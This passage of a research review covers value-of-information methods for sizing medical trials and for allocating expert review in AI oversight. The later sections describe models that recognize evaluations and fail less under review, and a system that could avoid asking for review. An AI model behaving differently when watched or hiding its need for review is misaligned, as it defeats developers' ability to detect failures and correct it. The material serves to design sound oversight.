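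Their example compares two ways of protecting Australian infants from respiratory syncytial virus, a common lung infection. Giving the infant protective antibodies, assumed to be current practice, costs $590, while vaccinating the mother costs $330. If preventing one medical visit is worth $5,200, vaccination is the better choice as long as it leads to fewer than five extra visits per 100 infants. If it leads to two, then with 300,000 births a year, each further year of using the antibodies loses about 300,000 × ($260 − 0.02 × $5,200) = $47 million, far more than the $1 million it costs to recruit another 500 mothers and infants.

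Dymock and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials in each of two scenarios, with at most 2,000 mother–infant pairs per trial. When vaccination led to two extra visits per 100 infants, the trials recruited 1,205 pairs on average and chose the better option 97.0% of the time. When it led to eight extra visits, they recruited 1,538 pairs on average and chose the better option 93.5% of the time. The rule looks only one analysis ahead, so it can stop too early, like the myopic rules for labeling. The researchers also tried looking two analyses ahead in one simulated trial from each scenario. This led to the same decisions but took about three days of computing instead of about five seconds.

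### What funders have done with the results

Funders have shown interest in value-of-information methods but rarely base decisions on them. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, complained that governments and funding agencies seldom formally assessed whether research was worth its cost. *Quantitative benefit–harm assessment for setting research priorities* describes subjective methods as probably the most common for setting priorities, although value-of-information analysis had gained popularity at large British and American agencies.

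The clearest test took place at SWOG, a US network for cancer trials. Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, estimated the value of nine proposed trials and showed the results to the committee that decides which proposals to forward for funding. The estimates ranged from −$2.1 billion to about $16.5 billion. Committee members scored each proposal before and after seeing them. The average score changed for eight of the nine, but no recommendation switched between approval and rejection. The proposal with the highest estimated value had the worst score both times. Afterwards, 42% of the members who answered a survey supported adding the estimates to the review process, 41% were neutral and 17% were opposed. In an earlier UK pilot, committees found the results interesting but did not act on them either.

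Value-adaptive trials have even less of a track record. Flight and colleagues could show only reanalyses of finished trials, and they suggest running the stopping rule alongside a conventional trial next. Value of information has entered official guidance in one area. Trial Forge, which advises researchers on whether to run further studies of trial methods, added it as a criterion in 2026. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* explains that the five existing criteria were unlikely ever to lead to a decision against another study.

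### Obstacles and replies

The prior is easy to criticize. SWOG's clinical experts struggled to say how uncertain they were about a treatment, and people proposing a trial tend to be optimistic. Carlson and colleagues therefore surveyed the whole disease committee, gave its members historical success rates, and offered an estimate from past SWOG trials as an alternative. Forster and colleagues avoided much of the problem by giving their prior the weight of only two pairs. Funders can also pay for small pilot studies.

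Other inputs can matter as much as the prior. Homer, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, used a pilot study of 218 women to estimate the value of a larger trial of bladder tests before surgery. The EVSI was £30 million. After subtracting £1.8 million for the research and £8.9 million for the delay in acting on the answer, the net gain was about £19 million, and the optimal trial size was 404 women. With a different quality-of-life questionnaire, the pilot supported the opposite policy and the EVSI doubled to £61 million. Both analyses support further research by a wide margin, so a funder can accept the disagreement.

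The value of evidence also scales with the number of future patients, which is uncertain. Heaps and Gavan (2026), in *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies*, found three analyses of treatments made from patients' own cells, for groups of 6, 36 and 400 patients a year. None had calculated an EVSI, and the population EVPI never exceeded about €2.3 million. For one therapy it was zero, because no research finding could have made the treatment cost-effective at a price of about €300,000. At a price that made it borderline cost-effective, the EVPI rose to about €4 million. Heaps and Gavan warn that analysts often assume a ten-year horizon without justifying it, although newer therapies may replace these ones sooner.

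At SWOG, investigators objected that the method penalized trials for rare cancers and trials of expensive drugs. The researchers responded with estimates per patient and estimates that ignored costs. This made the method more acceptable but weakened it. Estimates per patient don't show how many patients will benefit, which a funder with a limited budget needs to know. The estimates that ignored costs were positive for all nine proposals, so they couldn't identify a trial that wasn't worth running.

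EVSI also assumes that doctors will act on the trial's result. If only half the patients who should switch to the new treatment do, the population EVPI in the example with 10,000 patients falls from £2 million to £1 million. The best trial shrinks to about 90 pairs, with an ENBS of about £0.3 million. Analysts can include this switching rate in the EVSI, but the rate may depend on the size of the trial. About half the surgeons who answered a survey had changed their practice because of ProFHER. In 37% of Forster and colleagues' resampled versions of ProFHER, the trial stopped at half its size, and they doubt that a trial that small would have been credible enough to change surgeons' practice.

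Unfamiliarity with the method is easier to fix. No SWOG committee member knew it beforehand, but two thirds rated their knowledge as moderate or high by the end, and free software now does the calculations. Carlson and colleagues conclude that the remaining barriers are mainly cultural. Heath and colleagues also describe institutional barriers. A team that finds it needs a smaller trial than it proposed may have to return the money, and drug regulators have strict rules about what evidence they accept.

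### Why medicine suits the method

Several features of medicine make these calculations possible. An official body has stated what it will pay for a unit of health, so analysts don't have to invent the value of a correct decision. A health service chooses among a few treatments, and disease statistics give at least a rough count of the people the choice will affect. The treatment usually stays the same during and after the trial, unlike a model that its developers retrain every week.

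Health services often need an economic model to decide whether to adopt a treatment, so using it earlier to plan the trial costs relatively little. Medical evidence is also expensive enough to justify careful planning. A labeling project with 200 labels at $50 each costs $10,000, about the price of two pairs of patients in ProFHER, so its team could afford this kind of analysis only if it was very simple or could be reused across many projects.

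## Do the assumptions hold when experts oversee AI systems?

Overseeing AI systems offers few of the advantages that make these calculations practical in medicine. Experts read a system's answers, its code or the records of its actions, and a developer uses their verdicts to decide whether to release the system, restrict it or keep it running. No official body has set a price for a severe failure, and the system may behave differently under review. Most of the methods covered so far assume that the prior is roughly right, that the expert's verdict is the truth, that a label's value and cost can be measured in the same unit, and that the items do not react to being reviewed. Late verdicts, retraining and shared annotator errors, discussed earlier, make the calculations harder still.

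### Reviews that find nothing

Oversight often looks for rare, severe failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's data once in several thousand tasks. If experts read 3,000 random records and find no failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, because a system with that rate would produce 3,000 clean records only 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, since the bound is about 3 divided by the number of reviews. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a system would still fail 1,000 times in a million tasks. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean reviews, or 500,000 hours at ten minutes each.

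Under a one-step calculation, even the first of these reviews may not be worth buying. In the earlier release example, the developer believes that a model is safe with probability 0.7 and needs 0.75 to release it. Suppose that an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 uses, a safe one never fails, and experts recognize every failure. One clean review raises the developer's belief only from 0.7 to 0.7002. A failure would prove the model unsafe, but the developer would hold it back even without the review. The review's one-step value is therefore zero, as is that of each later review until 251 have come back clean.

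A series of 3,000 reviews is worth about $65,500, because the developer would then release every safe model and only 5% of unsafe ones. The developer can stop at the first failure, so it expects to buy about 2,390 reviews, and the series is worthwhile at up to about $27 per review. The usual check, which compares the value of one measurement with the value of two, fails here because both are zero. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* recommends finding the number of measurements with the highest average value, which here is about 885 reviews, worth an average of $37 each.

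The problem affects cautious developers more than optimistic ones. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) shows that a little information is usually worthless to a confident decision-maker, unless a single event can reverse the decision. A developer who is 90% sure the model is safe would release it, but one failure would reverse that decision, so a single review is worth 0.1 × 0.001 × $300,000 = $30.

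### A prior that leaves out the truth

The calculation above included only two possible failure rates, zero and 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.01%, the model will fail about 100 times in a million uses. But 3,000 reviews will find no failures 74% of the time, and the developer will then be 98% sure that the model never fails.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, worked out how much a wrong prior can cost a policy that earns between 0 and 1 in each of $H$ rounds. For Thompson's randomized rule, the loss in expected total reward is at most

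$$2H^2\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the true prior and the assumed one give to any event. The number of rounds enters squared because a wrong prior can change the choice in every round, and each changed choice affects what the policy learns afterwards. With 200 rounds and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 80 out of a possible 200. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.0025, it guarantees nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that for the least favorable priors, no bound can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

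One remedy is to estimate the prior from earlier, similar tasks. A developer could use expert reviews of its previous models, but this helps only if the new model resembles the earlier ones.

A wrong prior also affects which labels an adaptive policy buys. A developer who is almost certain that an agent handles billing safely will send few billing records to experts, and so will rarely see evidence that it doesn't. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing the hand-written prior with a model trained to predict the next outcome from past ones. The paper's bound on regret depends on how well that model predicts. Accurate prediction requires past outcomes from similar tasks, and few of these exist for rare failures.

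A team can also choose labels that remain useful when its model of the experts is somewhat wrong. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* picks the design with the best worst-case information gain across all models within a set distance of the assumed one. The team has to set that distance, because with no limit the worst case is that the labels have nothing to do with the truth, which makes every design worthless. In the experiments in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025), a related method did about as well as the standard one when the model was right and tended to do better when it was wrong. Some protection may therefore do little harm when the model is right, but the team needs at least a rough idea of how wrong the model could be.

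### Experts who cannot judge the work

An expert may judge short answers well and still miss an error in a long proof or a large change to a program. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) studies evaluators who are reliable in some contexts and biased in others, either because they lack expertise or because they tend to agree with whatever they are shown. Suppose eight of ten reviewers accept a certain kind of answer and two reject it. The verdicts look the same whether the eight are right or the two are, so the team can't tell which group is right by combining the verdicts unless it knows something more about the reviewers.

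The team therefore needs audits, which are occasional checks that reveal the truth. Ghasemi and Crowley's method uses audits to learn in which contexts each evaluator is reliable, then weights the evaluator's verdicts by that reliability. The method should err toward distrusting evaluators, because trusting a biased one introduces an error that more data will not remove, while ignoring a good one only reduces precision.

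In one simulation, two of ten evaluators were honest, three were honest in only half the contexts, and five approved everything. The method failed to learn whom to trust when it audited fewer than about 1% of rounds. Its performance improved steeply as audits increased to about 5% of rounds, then leveled off. Taking the median of the verdicts did worse than an ordinary method that trusted everyone equally.

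The 5% figure probably does not carry over to real oversight. The simulated biases covered large, regular regions, so random audits often landed in them. If experts are unreliable on only 0.1% of items, randomly auditing 5% of all items catches an unreliable one only once per 20,000 items on average. The evaluators were also artificial, and Ghasemi and Crowley exclude cases in which someone corrupts the audits. In practice, an audit might rely on a laboratory result, a program's behavior in use, or an error the team planted. For some advanced work, no such check may be available.

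A developer can still use fallible opinions safely if it also has some real outcomes. In *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026) estimate how a new policy would perform from the records of an old one. Annotators guess what would have happened after actions that nobody took. The method uses these guesses only to make a prediction, which it then corrects with the real outcomes, so biased guesses make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

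Adding one guess can make the prediction worse even when adding many would improve it. Suppose a team has two real outcomes for some action, each with variance 1, and can buy unbiased guesses with variance 4. The average of the two outcomes has variance 0.5. Adding one guess raises it to 6/9, or 0.67, and adding ten lowers it to 42/144, or 0.29. The guesses help only if the team adds more than four. The harm comes from giving a noisy guess the same weight as a real outcome, and a weighted average could avoid it.

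In experiments, buying guesses reduced the mean squared error by 21% in a simulated clinic and by 11% in a setting built from school records, compared with buying none. The full method did only slightly better than a greedy one that bought the best single guess at each step, even in a test designed to mislead the greedy method. All the annotators were simulated or were language models, so the results don't show how well the method would work with human experts.

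### Putting a price on harm

The release example assumed that an unsafe release would cause a $300,000 loss. If the loss were $30 million, the developer would need to be 99.7% sure that the model was safe, which takes 4,855 clean reviews. A series of 3,000 reviews would be worth nothing, because even a perfect result would not lead to a release. Without an agreed dollar value for the harm, the developer cannot tell which calculation applies.

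A fixed budget removes part of the difficulty, because the team then only has to compare harms with one another. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, divide a budget of human labels among many tasks on which an AI system has already made cheap predictions. If the aim is to estimate an average for each task as precisely as possible, the best number of labels for task $q$ is proportional to

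$$\sqrt{\frac{w_q A_q}{c_q}},$$

where $w_q$ is the task's importance, $c_q$ is the price of a label, and $A_q$ is the variance in human labels that the AI's predictions leave unexplained. A task that is four times as important gets twice as many labels, so moderate mistakes about importance do limited damage.

The weights don't determine how large the budget should be or when to stop labeling. Ye and colleagues justify the formula by assuming that the loss from a wrong estimate grows smoothly with its error. But a release decision depends on a threshold, so extra precision is worthless when the estimate is already far above or below it. Ye and colleagues leave the full use of decision losses to future work.

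### Systems that respond to review

An AI system may act differently during a test, whereas a photograph of a galaxy stays the same when someone classifies it. Some system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, describe models that recognize evaluations. Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of ordinary uses but recognizes 90% of reviews and never fails in those. Its failure rate under review is 0.01%, so 3,000 reviews will probably find no failures. If the model behaved the same under review, the developer could be 95% confident after 3,000 clean reviews that it fails in less than about 0.1% of uses. If the model could recognize up to 90% of reviews, the developer needs 30,000 clean reviews for the same bound, and if it could recognize all of them, no number is enough.

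Experts can instead read random records from ordinary use, chosen after the system has acted, so the system cannot detect a review in advance. However, any failure they find has already happened. This is acceptable for a badly worded answer, but not for a failure so severe that one instance is too many.

Even a cooperative system can make review harder when it has information the reviewer lacks. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way. Lifting an item is worth 430 points if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator can't see the sensor data and thinks there is a 30% chance of danger, so the expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and the operator would let the robot proceed. Asking for a review loses 100 points and would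 not change the operator's mind, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack will probably fall.

If the operator knew that the robot asks only when it detects danger, the request itself would be enough reason to stop. Tong calculates an average gain of 96 points per decision from such an agreement. A system's own requests can therefore help a labeling team direct expert time, if they are credible. But in the model, the robot and the operator have the same goals, apart from the robot's uncertainty about what the operator values. The model does not cover a system with other goals, which could choose never to ask.

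### Correcting for adaptive selection

Choosing which records to read based on earlier results also biases the results. Suppose a team reads one record from each of many task categories and reads a second only if the first shows a failure. In a category with a true failure rate of 10%, the observed rate is zero 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, the team reads a second record and the observed rate averages 55%. The overall average is 5.5%, little more than half the true rate.

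The bias makes the system look safer than it is. Categories whose first reviews happen to find few problems get no further reviews, while those that happen to start with many get more, which brings their observed rate closer to the true one. Pooling the reviews from all categories makes the system look riskier than it is when the categories differ in risk, because the riskier ones supply more of the reviews.

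The team can correct this bias with the weighting described earlier for checking a biased judge, provided it selects records at random and keeps the selection probabilities. Suppose the team reads the second record with probability 0.9 after a failure and 0.1 after a clean record. A plain average of the reviews still gives 6.4%. The team should instead count the second record as its result divided by the probability of reading it, or as zero if nobody read it. Averaged over many categories, this weighted result equals the true rate whatever the first record showed, so averaging it with the first record's result gives the true rate of 10%.

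This correction adds noise because one unlikely discovery can change the estimate a lot. Starting from an automatic prediction and using the reviews only to correct it reduces the noise. Weighting cannot fix a rule that gives some records no chance of review.

*Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to sequences of decisions, so it is relevant to AI agents that act in many steps. Annotators read each record in order and may stop partway, so the probability of reviewing a later step is the product of the review probabilities up to that step. If the first step has a 50% chance of review and the second has a 40% chance once the first is reviewed, the second step is reviewed 20% of the time and its label counts five times. The best probabilities are higher where a label is expected to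 change the final estimate more.

One study tested a method for choosing which records experts should label, using notes that outreach workers wrote about 775 homeless clients. The goal was to estimate what would happen if the workers contacted each client more often. For the same precision, the method needed 26 to 31% fewer expert labels than random selection when estimating housing placements, and 25 to 28% fewer when estimating progress toward a housing application. An existing method that targeted only the uncertainty of the labels gained little, because it ignored which records were most relevant to the new policy.

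The language model that supplied the cheap labels did worst on major milestones, the category closest to a rare event. Human annotators found a major milestone in 4.6% of notes, while the model, before training on expert labels, found one in only about 1%. The experts' labels corrected the estimate, so these misses did not bias it.

The study's budgets were far larger than most oversight budgets. The savings above came from annotating 30 to 60% of the records, whereas a developer with millions of agent records may be unable to read even 1%. The method also assumes that the annotations are correct. Chae and colleagues explain that random errors only add noise, but when experts disagree because no single right answer exists, the method estimates their average judgment. The test also could not detect all the progress that the automatic labels missed, because people checked only the notes that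 a trained version of the model rated highest for each client and period.

### Learning where the AI is unreliable

In a paper first posted in April 2026, Ye and colleagues reported one of the closest tests of adaptive human validation. They used 68 survey questions answered by more than 2,000 people, and a language model had predicted each person's answers from a profile. The predictions did not help on 38% of the questions. Ye and colleagues' method starts with a few human answers per question and estimates how much variance the predictions leave unexplained. It then repeatedly collects another answer to the question where that answer is likely to reduce the total error most, using optimistic estimates of the unexplained variance.

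The researchers compared each method with an ideal planner who knew every question's difficulty in advance. With budgets of 500 to 2,000 answers, an even split had 10 to 12% more error than the planner, and the adaptive method had 2 to 6% more. Since error is inversely proportional to the budget, the adaptive method needs about 6 to 8% fewer human answers than an even split to reach the same error. Estimating difficulty in a separate pilot study did worse than the even split at most budgets, because about six answers per question were too few for a good estimate. When the researchers made all the questions equally difficult, the even split was best.

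A greedy version without the optimistic estimates had 128% more error than the planner. It relied on its first few answers, so a question that looked easy by chance got almost no more answers. The same would happen with rare failures. If the first three reviews of a category find no failures, its estimated variance is zero, and a greedy policy never returns to it.

The test leaves out much of what makes oversight difficult. In a survey, a person's answer is the truth by definition, but an expert's verdict on a long proof may be wrong. The researchers also drew repeatedly from existing answers, treated the questions as independent, and kept the AI fixed during the test.

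The method's objective also suits common errors better than rare ones. If the automatic predictions are no help, a category that fails 0.1% of the time has a variance of about 0.001, while one that fails half the time has a variance of 0.25. With equal weights and prices, the formula gives the rare failure about one sixteenth as many labels as the common one. To give both the same number of labels, the team would have to treat precision on the rare failure as 250 times as important.
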